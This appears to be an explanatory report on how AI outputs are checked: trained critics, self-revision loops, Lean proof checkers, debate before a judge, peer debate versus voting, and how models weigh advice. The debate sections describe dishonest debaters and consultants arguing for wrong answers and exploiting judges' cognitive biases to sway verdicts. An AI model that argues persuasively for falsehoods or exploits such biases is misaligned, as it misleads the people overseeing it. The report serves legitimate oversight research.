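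The choice of prompt and model can greatly change a verifier's strictness. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the strictest combination approved only 26% of valid proofs, but about 95% of the proofs it approved were valid. The most lenient approved 91% of valid proofs, but only 32% of the proofs it approved were valid. The strict combination suits a gate where accepting a wrong proof would do serious harm, while the lenient one makes sense only as a rough filter before a better check.

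### Training a critic

Developers can also train a critic with reinforcement learning, most obviously by rewarding each critique that leads to a correct final answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this reward alone produces critics that can't reliably tell correct drafts from incorrect ones.

Critics rewarded for any correct final answer became cautious about suggesting changes. They led the solver to spoil fewer correct drafts but hardly improved at getting wrong ones fixed. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. These critics pushed for changes, which repaired more wrong drafts but put more correct ones at risk. Under either reward, the critics got better at judging one kind of draft and worse at judging the other.

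Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages while the solver stays fixed. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward when its verdict on the draft matches the answer key. In the second, it receives a reward when the revised answer is right and a smaller one when its verdict is correct. A penalty in this stage keeps the critic close to its first-stage behaviour. The answer key is needed only during training. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for both solver and critic.

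| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a critic | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 |
| With a critic trained by imitation | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 |
| With the best rival method | 54.06 | 81.35 | 64.96 |
| With Critique-RL | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 |
| Correct verdicts, imitation | 67.59 | 79.42 | 68.67 |
| Correct verdicts, Critique-RL | 85.20 | 90.43 | 78.09 |

The average gain over the solver alone is 9 points. On AQuA, a 254-question multiple-choice test, the gain is only six questions, and the lead over the best rival method is two questions. The main comparison has no condition in which the solver revises without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second pass itself. Xi and colleagues also report the best result from each training run. If they chose it by test score, the figures are somewhat too high.

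The first stage matters less than you would expect from the paper's argument. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, skipping it lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA. Skipping the second stage lowered it by 2.7 points on MATH and 2.0 on AQuA. The second stage still rewards correct verdicts, which may be why a critic can do fairly well without the first.

### Critics that approve almost everything

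Imitation training can produce a critic that rarely objects. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a short critique and a verdict after each step of its own reasoning. The model was first trained to imitate about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. After this training, it approved 98.8% of its correct final answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones.

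The researchers then used reinforcement learning with one reward for solving the problem and another for a correct verdict on the final answer. They also trained a version without the verdict reward. Adding that reward raised the share of wrong steps the critic caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, but lowered the share of right steps it approved from 93.9% to 85.1%.

Much of this change came from the critic becoming stricter. Its d′ (the signal-detection measure described earlier) for wrong steps rose only from about 1.07 to 1.22. For final answers, d′ was about 1.05 after imitation training and 1.08 at the end, although the share of wrong answers caught had nearly quadrupled to 42.6%. These d′ values are rough because they are calculated from averages over five benchmarks. They suggest that the imitation-trained critic could already distinguish right from wrong to some extent but set its threshold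 for objecting far too high.

The better critic didn't improve the model's answers. The finished model solved 48.4% of problems when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when a different prompt turned them off. Similarly, the critic with an AUROC of 0.94 made agents worse despite its accurate detection. The critiques may still help a reader locate an error. The study covers one small model and one training run, and GPT-5-mini supplied the labels for individual steps. The labels for final answers came from the answer key and show the same pattern.

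### Repeating until the critic approves

A critic's verdict can also decide when revision stops. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on 1,730 examples, many of which contained a critique and, where the draft was wrong, a corrected solution. The trained model writes a solution, critiques it and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "correct", the system returns that solution. Otherwise the model revises it and critiques the new version, up to a fixed number of rounds.

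On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.3% without the loop, 62.7% with one round and 66.5% with three. Ordinary training on the same problems gave 57.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from the loop. By contrast, training alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 72.1% to 77.7%, and one round of critique added about two points.

The smaller model appears to improve even more on GPQA, from 20.7% before training to 44.4% with the loop, but some of this gain may come from fixing how it gives its answers. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a model that scores below that is probably failing to finish its answers or writing them in a form the marking program can't read. On AIME 2024, three rounds raised token use from 13,500 to 24,900 per problem, and the comparisons don't include a majority vote with the same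 number of tokens. The paper's largest headline gain is 18.2 points on AIME 2025, but its table shows 14.2.

The loop makes the model the gatekeeper for its own work. If it approves a wrong solution, no later round can fix it.

### Tests and proof checkers

A verifier can run software tests or a proof checker instead of relying on a model's opinion. Software tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can still pass a wrong program, because they cover only the cases that someone thought of, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that faulty tests can also reject correct programs. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter because it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules. A proof that passes therefore establishes the statement it was written for.

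Tests written by a model depend on that model's judgement. *Veritas* (2026) has an agent write verifiers for other agents' work. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, removing the component that turns evidence and rules into verdicts lowered the verifiers' agreement score from 0.787 to 0.250. Without that component, the agent wrote more checks, and these rejected more of the correct work.

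Proof checkers have a similar gap, because someone first has to translate the problem into formal language. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the errors this translation can introduce in *Magenta*. In their system, one model solves a problem in ordinary language, a second writes the problem and answer as a Lean statement, and a third writes a proof for Lean to check. Before the proof stage, a judging model compares the statement with the original problem and can send it back.

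The researchers removed that judge and ran the system on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. Lean accepted 11 proofs, but five of them certified wrong answers because the statements they proved did not match the problems. With the judge, the system produced 19 accepted proofs, all for right answers. Even so, 19 correct results are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The judge is also a model, so the guarantee still depends partly on a model's judgment.

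### Proving, checking and revising

Several recent mathematical systems write a proof, check it and revise it in a loop, and many use a model as the checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that one such pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than its models solved without the loop. Aletheia, a system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, solved six of ten unpublished research problems. These scores show that the whole loop can work, but they don't separate the checker's contribution from the benefit of repeated attempts.

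A missed error can spread in systems that build on earlier results. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, in which many workers add claims to a shared collection after a model reviews each one. If the reviewer passes a false claim, other workers may use it in their own proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, which tries to make review more reliable by having one agent propose errors and another check whether they are real. This should reduce false rejections, but it does less about errors that neither agent notices. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns that surviving an attempt to find errors is evidence for a claim but doesn't certify it, since the prover and the verifier may share a mistake.

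Other systems use Lean as the checker. *Ax-Prover* (2025) runs Lean as a final gate, although the agent that writes the proof can also run it. The extra check is necessary because the agent sometimes stops while errors remain or runs out of steps. The gate works here because it forces a reliable check that the agent could otherwise skip.

Lean also returns error messages, which the next attempt can use as advice. *VERITAS* (2026), which describes an unrelated system that searches for Lean proofs, tested how much these messages help. When the model couldn't see the failed attempts and their errors, the system proved four fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5, a drop unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03), and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna. Both losses are about 2% of the theorems the full system solved. Letting the search continue from steps Lean had already confirmed helped more, adding 8 theorems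 with Haiku and 13 with Luna. The system's model critic mainly cut the cost of the search, by 29% with Haiku and 21% with Luna.

Leang and colleagues report a much larger benefit from feedback. On AIME 2026, their system solved all 30 problems when it used Lean's messages to revise its proofs, and 29 when it generated new proofs without them. On IMO 2026, it solved all six problems with revision and one with new proofs. With only six problems, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06. The version without feedback also seems to have been limited to new proofs of its first answer, while the revising version could redo the mathematics and did so about six times per problem. Some of the difference may therefore come from the freedom to change the answer, which doesn't require feedback.

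## Debate as advice and as group decision

Most questions that people ask a model have answers that no program can check the way Lean checks a proof. Debate is meant for these questions, in the hope that one model will expose another's errors. The term covers two designs. In *debate before a judge*, described with the jacket problem, the arguments are advice to the judge. In *peer debate*, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote, so each model is both a reviewer and one of the deciders.

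### The proposal for debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the first design in *AI safety via debate* (2018), as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to convince a judge. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, the honest debater can point to the weak step in its opponent's case, and the judge has to assess only that step.

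The mathematical argument for debate is that, with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too long to check directly. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols that need only a polynomial number. The 2018 paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits, so it did not test whether debate would work in ordinary language with human judges.

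### Debaters who had read the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. They argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

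The comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The researchers ran every consultancy twice, once with the model arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over the judge alone in both rows. The consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 points even though it was wrong half the time, probably because its verified quotations gave them information about a story they had not read. Letting people question the debaters did not raise accuracy further.

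Much of this gain depends on the judge not having read the story. A model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, compared with 76% when it relied on debate. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. On tasks where only the debaters had the source text, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone. Judges that could read the text themselves did better still.

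The results were much less encouraging on mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where judge and debaters had the same information. Debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate than when it answered alone. GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. With this many comparisons, GPT-3.5's p-value of just under 5% is weak evidence of a benefit.

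### Why consultancy is a weak baseline

If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, its choice of side gives the judge no information, and a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Beating consultancy may therefore show only that hearing both sides does less harm than hearing one side picked at random. Testing whether debate helps requires measuring the judge's accuracy without any advice as well. If a judge gets 70% right alone, 68% after a debate and 60% after a consultancy, debate beats consultancy by 8 points but lowers the judge's accuracy by 2.

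In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded what people believed before and after hearing the arguments. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, judged claims about the disease with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. The repair and damage counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
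|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Right before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Right after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right answers damaged | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate and consultancy corrected the same share of wrong answers, and debate did better only because it changed half as many right answers to wrong ones. By the formula used earlier in this report, debate leaves accuracy unchanged when the judge starts out wrong about 25% of the time. These judges started out wrong 37% of the time, so debate made them more accurate. If the same rates held, it would make people less accurate if they already got more than three-quarters of such claims right.

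Debate added only 6.9 of the 10 points in its headline advantage over consultancy. The rest arose because the debate sessions began 1.8 points ahead and consultancy lowered scores by 1.4 points. The study had no condition in which people reconsidered their answers without debate or consultancy, so part of the 6.9-point gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

In the same data, people's accuracy with a consultant depends on how often the consultant is wrong. When it argued for the truth, people were right in 183 of 218 sessions (84%). When it argued for the falsehood, they were right in 86 of 230 (37%). If people reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, more often than with debate. Consultancy and debate would tie if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

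*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Most people who use an AI system are in this position. The model normally argues for the answer it prefers, and Kenton and colleagues also tested this version of consultancy. Their consultant picked the right answer on 84% of the questions without an information gap, and judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Debate is therefore most useful when there is a substantial risk that the advisor is wrong or dishonest, and it can reduce accuracy when the advisor is usually right.

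### Newer models as debaters

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technical topics. The debaters' advantage was greater ability, not access to private documents. The study ran five experiments with 507 people. In the main one, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

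The rise is encouraging, but initial accuracy was below 50%. Each question had two options, so people could have made over half of the gain by abandoning their first answers and guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0.

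Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Both started with far fewer errors to correct than the people did. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that without an information gap, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can check this before building anything by having the debater and judge models each answer the test questions alone.

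### When the wrong side argues better

Average accuracy can hide the harm that a persuasive debater does when arguing for the wrong answer. To measure this harm, a developer can record the judge's answer before the debate, then have the stronger debater argue each question twice, once for each answer. Repair and damage should be reported separately for the two assignments. Suppose the judge is right on 60 of 100 questions alone, on 80 when the stronger debater defends the correct answer, and on 50 when it defends the wrong one. The average with debate is 65, which is 5 more than the judge gets right alone, even though the judge gets 10 fewer right when the stronger debater defends the wrong answer.

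Consultancy is the extreme case, because nobody rebuts a consultant who argues for the wrong answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants arguing for a falsehood talked people out of a right answer in 71 of 140 sessions, while those arguing for the truth talked people out of a wrong answer in 62 of 83, a modest advantage for the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with language models. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their answer, and false claims were relatively less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth.

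The effect of persuasive skill on a judge's accuracy can depend on whether the debater faces an opponent. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, this made judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When a single consultant argued without an opponent, the same method made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues later found a weaker benefit from stronger debaters, so the effect may depend on whether judges have quotations to check.

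Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated persuasion from truth more directly. In debates about four detective stories, they rewrote the speeches of either the right side or the wrong side. The rewritten speeches were longer, used jargon, contained logical fallacies, or relied on an early impression. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so rewriting the wrong side's speeches instead of the right side's would move verdicts about 17 points away from the right answer.

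That figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary bad rhetoric, since the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six test models. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the same side always spoke first in each story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been harder to solve. A cleaner test would swap the speaking order within each story.

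### Peer debate and the vote

Du and colleagues introduced the best-known form of peer debate in 2023. Each model, usually called an agent, first answers alone. In every later round, it reads the other agents' latest answers and reasoning, then writes a new answer. After the last round, the group takes the most common answer. Any gain could come from the discussion or from the vote alone. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that peer debate did no better than a vote over the same number of answers.

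Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by also counting the votes before any discussion. They used five agents on seven sets of questions. In one design every agent read all the others' answers, in another each read only some of them, and in a third a central agent combined the answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
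|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| All read all, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| All read all, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each reads some, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting alone added 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama. This was more than the whole gain from debate, because even the best discussion then lowered the score by about 3 points. The paper describes voting and debate as roughly equal, but voting did better on its reported averages. Voting's advantage didn't come from using more answers, since it used five and two rounds of full discussion used 15. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods nearly tied on the two sets tested.

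### Why discussion might not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. Suppose each of five agents holds ten points of belief, six on the right answer and four on a wrong one. An agent picks its answer at random in proportion to its points, so it is right 60% of the time. The agents announce their answers, and each agent then adds one point to an answer for every agent that chose it, including itself.

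On average, three of the five announced answers are right. Each agent then has 6 + 3 = 9 points out of 15 on the right answer, which is still 60%. If all five are right, belief rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if none are, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 60%, and the same holds in every later round. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*.

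The vote, by contrast, turns a slight lead into a larger one. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. In this example, a vote taken after one round of discussion would be right only 67.5% of the time, because the agents are individually no more accurate and now tend to be wrong together.

The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The first is that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does when copies of one model all read each other. The second, more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. A sound argument then has no more effect than a bad one, which rules out the mechanism that is supposed to make debate work. The theorem therefore shows that discussion can help only if it moves agents towards right answers more readily than towards wrong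 ones, not that debate is useless.

Some of the measured results were worse than the model predicts. On simple arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and the vote was right 99% of the time. The group's answer was right 76% of the time after two rounds of full discussion and 67% after five. Losing independence could lower the vote's accuracy to that of a single agent, but not below it, so the agents must have been talking each other out of right answers.

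The researchers also tried to protect right answers during the discussion. In one version, an agent that agreed with the majority had to keep its answer. In another, each agent had a 30% chance of copying the majority. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds of full discussion to about 76.3%, just short of the plain vote's 76.9%. A version that froze every right answer reached over 82%, but it used the answer key to identify them.

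### Where discussion beat the vote

Discussion beat voting on some tasks. On professional medicine questions, Qwen scored 79.4% with voting and up to 81.6% with discussion. When the agents had roles such as doctor and psychologist, the scores were 82.4% with voting and up to 84.2% with discussion. These leads amount to five or six questions out of 272, and discussion used at least three times as many answers as voting did.

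*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains in groups of three to seven agents. These groups often combined different models and sometimes had tools or documents. The table compares the majority answer after the first round with the group's final answer. The rates are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Questions | First majority right | Final answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate |
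|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 41% | 61% | 42% | 12% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 54% | 66% | 29% | 3% |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 21% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| FinQA (finance) | 37% | 48% | 20% | 5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7% | 63% | 61% | 5% |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 71% | 62% | 11% | 17% |

Groups improved on five of the six sets and got worse on Ethics. The 56-point gain on MedQA can't all be real, because the first answers scored only 7%, far below random guessing on a multiple-choice test. Many of those answers must have been missing or unreadable. In 46% of all debates, at least one agent gave no usable answer at some point, so unusable answers probably inflate the other gains too.

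None of these comparisons gave the vote as much compute as the discussion, so there is little evidence that peer debate beats a vote with equal compute. A real advantage is most plausible on tasks where an agent can present evidence the others can check, such as a passage from a document. Discussion made results worse on moral judgements, which offer little evidence of this kind.

### Conformity to the majority

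A vote always overrules a minority, so discussion can improve on a vote only if a correct minority can persuade the rest. In Pitre and colleagues' runs, the group adopted a correct minority's answer in 5.8% of debates and did not in 13.5%. On Ethics, the figures were 1.9% and 28.8%.

Larger groups made it harder for a correct minority to win. Its wins fell from 7.9% of debates with three agents to 2.5% with seven, while its losses rose from 11.4% to 17.7%. Adding agents brings in more answers, but a lone correct agent then faces more agents who disagree with it.

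Carro and colleagues studied panels of model judges that discussed a debate before deciding. When all the judges were the same model, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even when the right minority had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. To test whether the number of peers making an argument sways an agent, a developer can show it the same argument from one peer and from four. Swapping the names on the arguments would show whether the agent defers to a particular peer instead.

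### How groups lose a right correction

Pitre and colleagues also classified what went wrong. They ran 7,300 debates, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and studied the 3,211 failures that had lasted more than one round. A model summarised each failure and assigned it one or more labels from a taxonomy that the researchers had built from the same runs. Its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 for the detailed categories.

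| What went wrong | Failed debates, of 3,211 |
|---|---|
| The group kept a wrong framing after a correction | 1,993 (62%) |
| The group agreed too early | 1,913 (60%) |
| A moderator or the hierarchy failed | 1,379 (43%) |
| The group stayed anchored and did not recover | 1,067 (33%) |
| Agents converged without checking | 1,053 (33%) |

Errors were most common in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. In a typical failure, the agents settle on a shared reading of the question, and then one of them offers a correction or new evidence. The others keep the old reading, whether or not they acknowledge the new information. Early agreement is especially harmful in these systems because most of the debates stopped as soon as everyone agreed. Groups that had agreed too early were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction as other groups at the same stage.

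The counts describe failures but don't prove what caused them. A debate that ended with the wrong answer will almost always look like one that failed to recover. The paper therefore compares the failures with 500 successful debates and reports early agreement in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. But the model that labelled the failures was told they were failures, while the one that labelled the successes was not told how they had ended. In a separate set of 304 debates, the labelling model was never told the outcome, and each success was paired with a failure on the same question. Early agreement was about equally common in both groups, so it may be much less distinctive of failure than the main comparison suggests.

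The agents' confidence also did not show whether a debate had reached the right answer. Between the first and last rounds, their stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended wrong and 5.5 points in those that ended right, and it finished near 90% in both. Better evidence helped most. Giving agents documents to search cut the failure rate on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

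## How much weight the decider gives to advice

A decider can give advice too little weight or too much. Suppose a model gets 75% of two-option questions right on its own. If it ignores an advisor that is right 90% of the time, it stays at 75%. If it always follows an advisor that is right 60% of the time, it drops to 60%. The right weight depends on how reliable the advisor is compared with the decider, so a high rate of following advice is a good sign only when the advice is good.

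### Weight of advice

Researchers who study how people take advice use a ratio called the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 60 sweets, hears a guess of 80, and settles on 65. The weight given to the advice is (65 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely.

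Statistics gives a best weight to compare this with. If neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the average squared error is smallest when:

weight = (decider's typical error)² / [(decider's typical error)² + (advisor's typical error)²]

If both people are typically off by 10 sweets, the best weight is 0.5 and the best final guess is 70. If the advisor is typically off by only 5, the weight rises to 0.8 and the guess to 76. If the advisor is typically off by 20, the weight falls to 0.2 and the guess to 64. A weight of 0.25 is therefore much too low if the advisor is as accurate as the decider, but slightly too high if the advisor's errors are twice as large.

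The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. With an initial estimate of 60, advice of 61 and a final estimate of 63, the weight is 3. Averages can mislead too, since a decider that ignores advice half the time and adopts it fully the other half has the same average weight as one that always moves halfway to the advice.

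The measure makes little sense for answers that are either right or wrong. If the draft answer to the jacket problem is $44 and the critique proposes $48, moving halfway to $46 is no help. For such questions, a developer can instead measure how much the advice changes the decider's confidence in its first answer. The easiest way is to ask the decider to state its confidence as a percentage before and after it sees the advice. But models' stated confidence can be unreliable, as in the group debates where it ended near 90% whether the answer was right or wrong. Researchers with access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer can use those instead.

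### How far confidence should move

Bayes' rule gives the ideal change in confidence after advice. Suppose a model answers a question with two options and is 80% confident, but an advisor that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. Across 100 questions answered with 80% confidence, the model is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The advisor disagrees with 30% of the right answers (24) and 70% of the wrong ones (14). So when they disagree, the model is right in 24 of 38 cases, and it should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 80% to 63%.

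With *c* for the model's confidence and *a* for the advisor's accuracy, the calculation is:

confidence after disagreement = *c*·(1 − *a*) / [*c*·(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)·*a*]

If the advisor agrees instead, confidence should rise to 90%. The formula also implies that, on two-option questions, the decider should switch only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than the decider's own confidence. The formula assumes that the advisor's errors are independent of the decider's, which is often untrue of two language models.

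### Hiding a model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this ideal. Their main tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. After the model answered each question, the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right.

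A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It also described another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, which agreed, disagreed or gave no visible answer. The model then gave its final answer. Because the prompt was the model's only record of its first attempt, "xx" erased that record completely, which experimenters cannot do with a human subject's memory.

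The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer and how far its final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal. The 12% is calculated from the paper's averages.

| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0 points |
| None | Shown | 0% | 21 points too high |
| Agrees | Hidden | close to 0% | 5 points too high |
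| Agrees | Shown | 0% | 9 points too high |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85% | 30 points too low |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39% | 9 points too high |

Two biases account for this pattern. One is that the model gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. In the earlier example, a fall 2.58 times as large would take confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would wrongly abandon its first answer.

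Seeing its own answer also made the model more confident, an effect psychologists call *choice-supportive bias*. With the answer visible, the two biases nearly cancelled out, leaving confidence slightly too high after disagreement. The paper reports that opposing advice had twice its proper effect in this condition too, but only after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer. Most review stages show the decider its draft, so a developer can't infer from the 2.58 figure that the decider will give in too easily.

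The 2.58 figure is also a less reliable measure of this effect than the 30-point gap, because it divides the actual change by the ideal change. An advisor that is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, so the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined. When the ideal change is small, even a modest actual change produces a very large ratio.

Another result does not rely on ratios. The researchers used 10,000 questions per condition, kept the first answer hidden, and found the confidence level below which Gemma switched answers more than half the time when the advisor disagreed. By the rule above, this level should equal the advisor's accuracy.

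| Stated accuracy of the advisor | Ideal threshold | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The confidence threshold above which Gemma kept its own answer rose with the advisor's stated accuracy. But Gemma gave up answers it was 75% sure of even when the advisor was no more accurate than a coin toss. Its behaviour changed abruptly around each threshold, from nearly always switching below it to usually keeping its answer above it.

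### Why seeing the answer matters

The model might have kept its visible answer just by copying it. To check, the researchers gave it a task it always got right, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it was still reading the question. But it kept an obvious error in about a quarter of cases, although in some of these the advice also supported the error.

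The source of the answer mattered more. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). The bias therefore seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which tested 19 models on tasks adapted from psychology, also found that models may favour their earlier choice when evaluating options.

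GPT-4o showed both biases in smaller tests. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to its earlier answers when it could see them, but the researchers could not access the probabilities needed to measure its confidence. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Kumaran and colleagues later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The advisor in these experiments was fictitious. It agreed or disagreed according to the experimental condition, whether or not the first answer was right, so the results show how much weight the models gave to advice but not whether advice improved their accuracy. The advice also contained no reasons. A decider that receives a written critique can check the argument as well as consider the advisor's overall accuracy.

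### Feedback written with the right answer in hand

*Feedback Friction* tested models on advice that did contain reasons. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, answered questions from nine sets. GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on each wrong answer, using the correct answer and a full solution if one existed. A program removed the final answer from the feedback, and the model being tested tried again, up to ten times.

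Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

The GPQA shortfall is more informative because each question has only four options. A model that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it understood none of the feedback. But the models often returned to the same one or two options round after round.

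Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude still made at the end. Depending on the question set, it labeled 63% to 100% of them as failures to follow good feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its labels. However, a model that understands the feedback but can't do the mathematics may look the same as one that ignores it.

One of the paper's published examples is also doubtful. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution), Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug. It then received feedback to look for a different crop, but the feedback could not include the crop's name, and the model chose wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's work on wheat, so the model may have been right to keep its answer, and the answer key may have been wrong.

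Several plausible explanations for the resistance failed. The models did not resist more on problems that needed more steps. On questions about people and things, resistance was unrelated to how often readers looked up the subject on Wikipedia, a rough measure of the model's familiarity with it. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of unusually hard questions can't explain the plateau.

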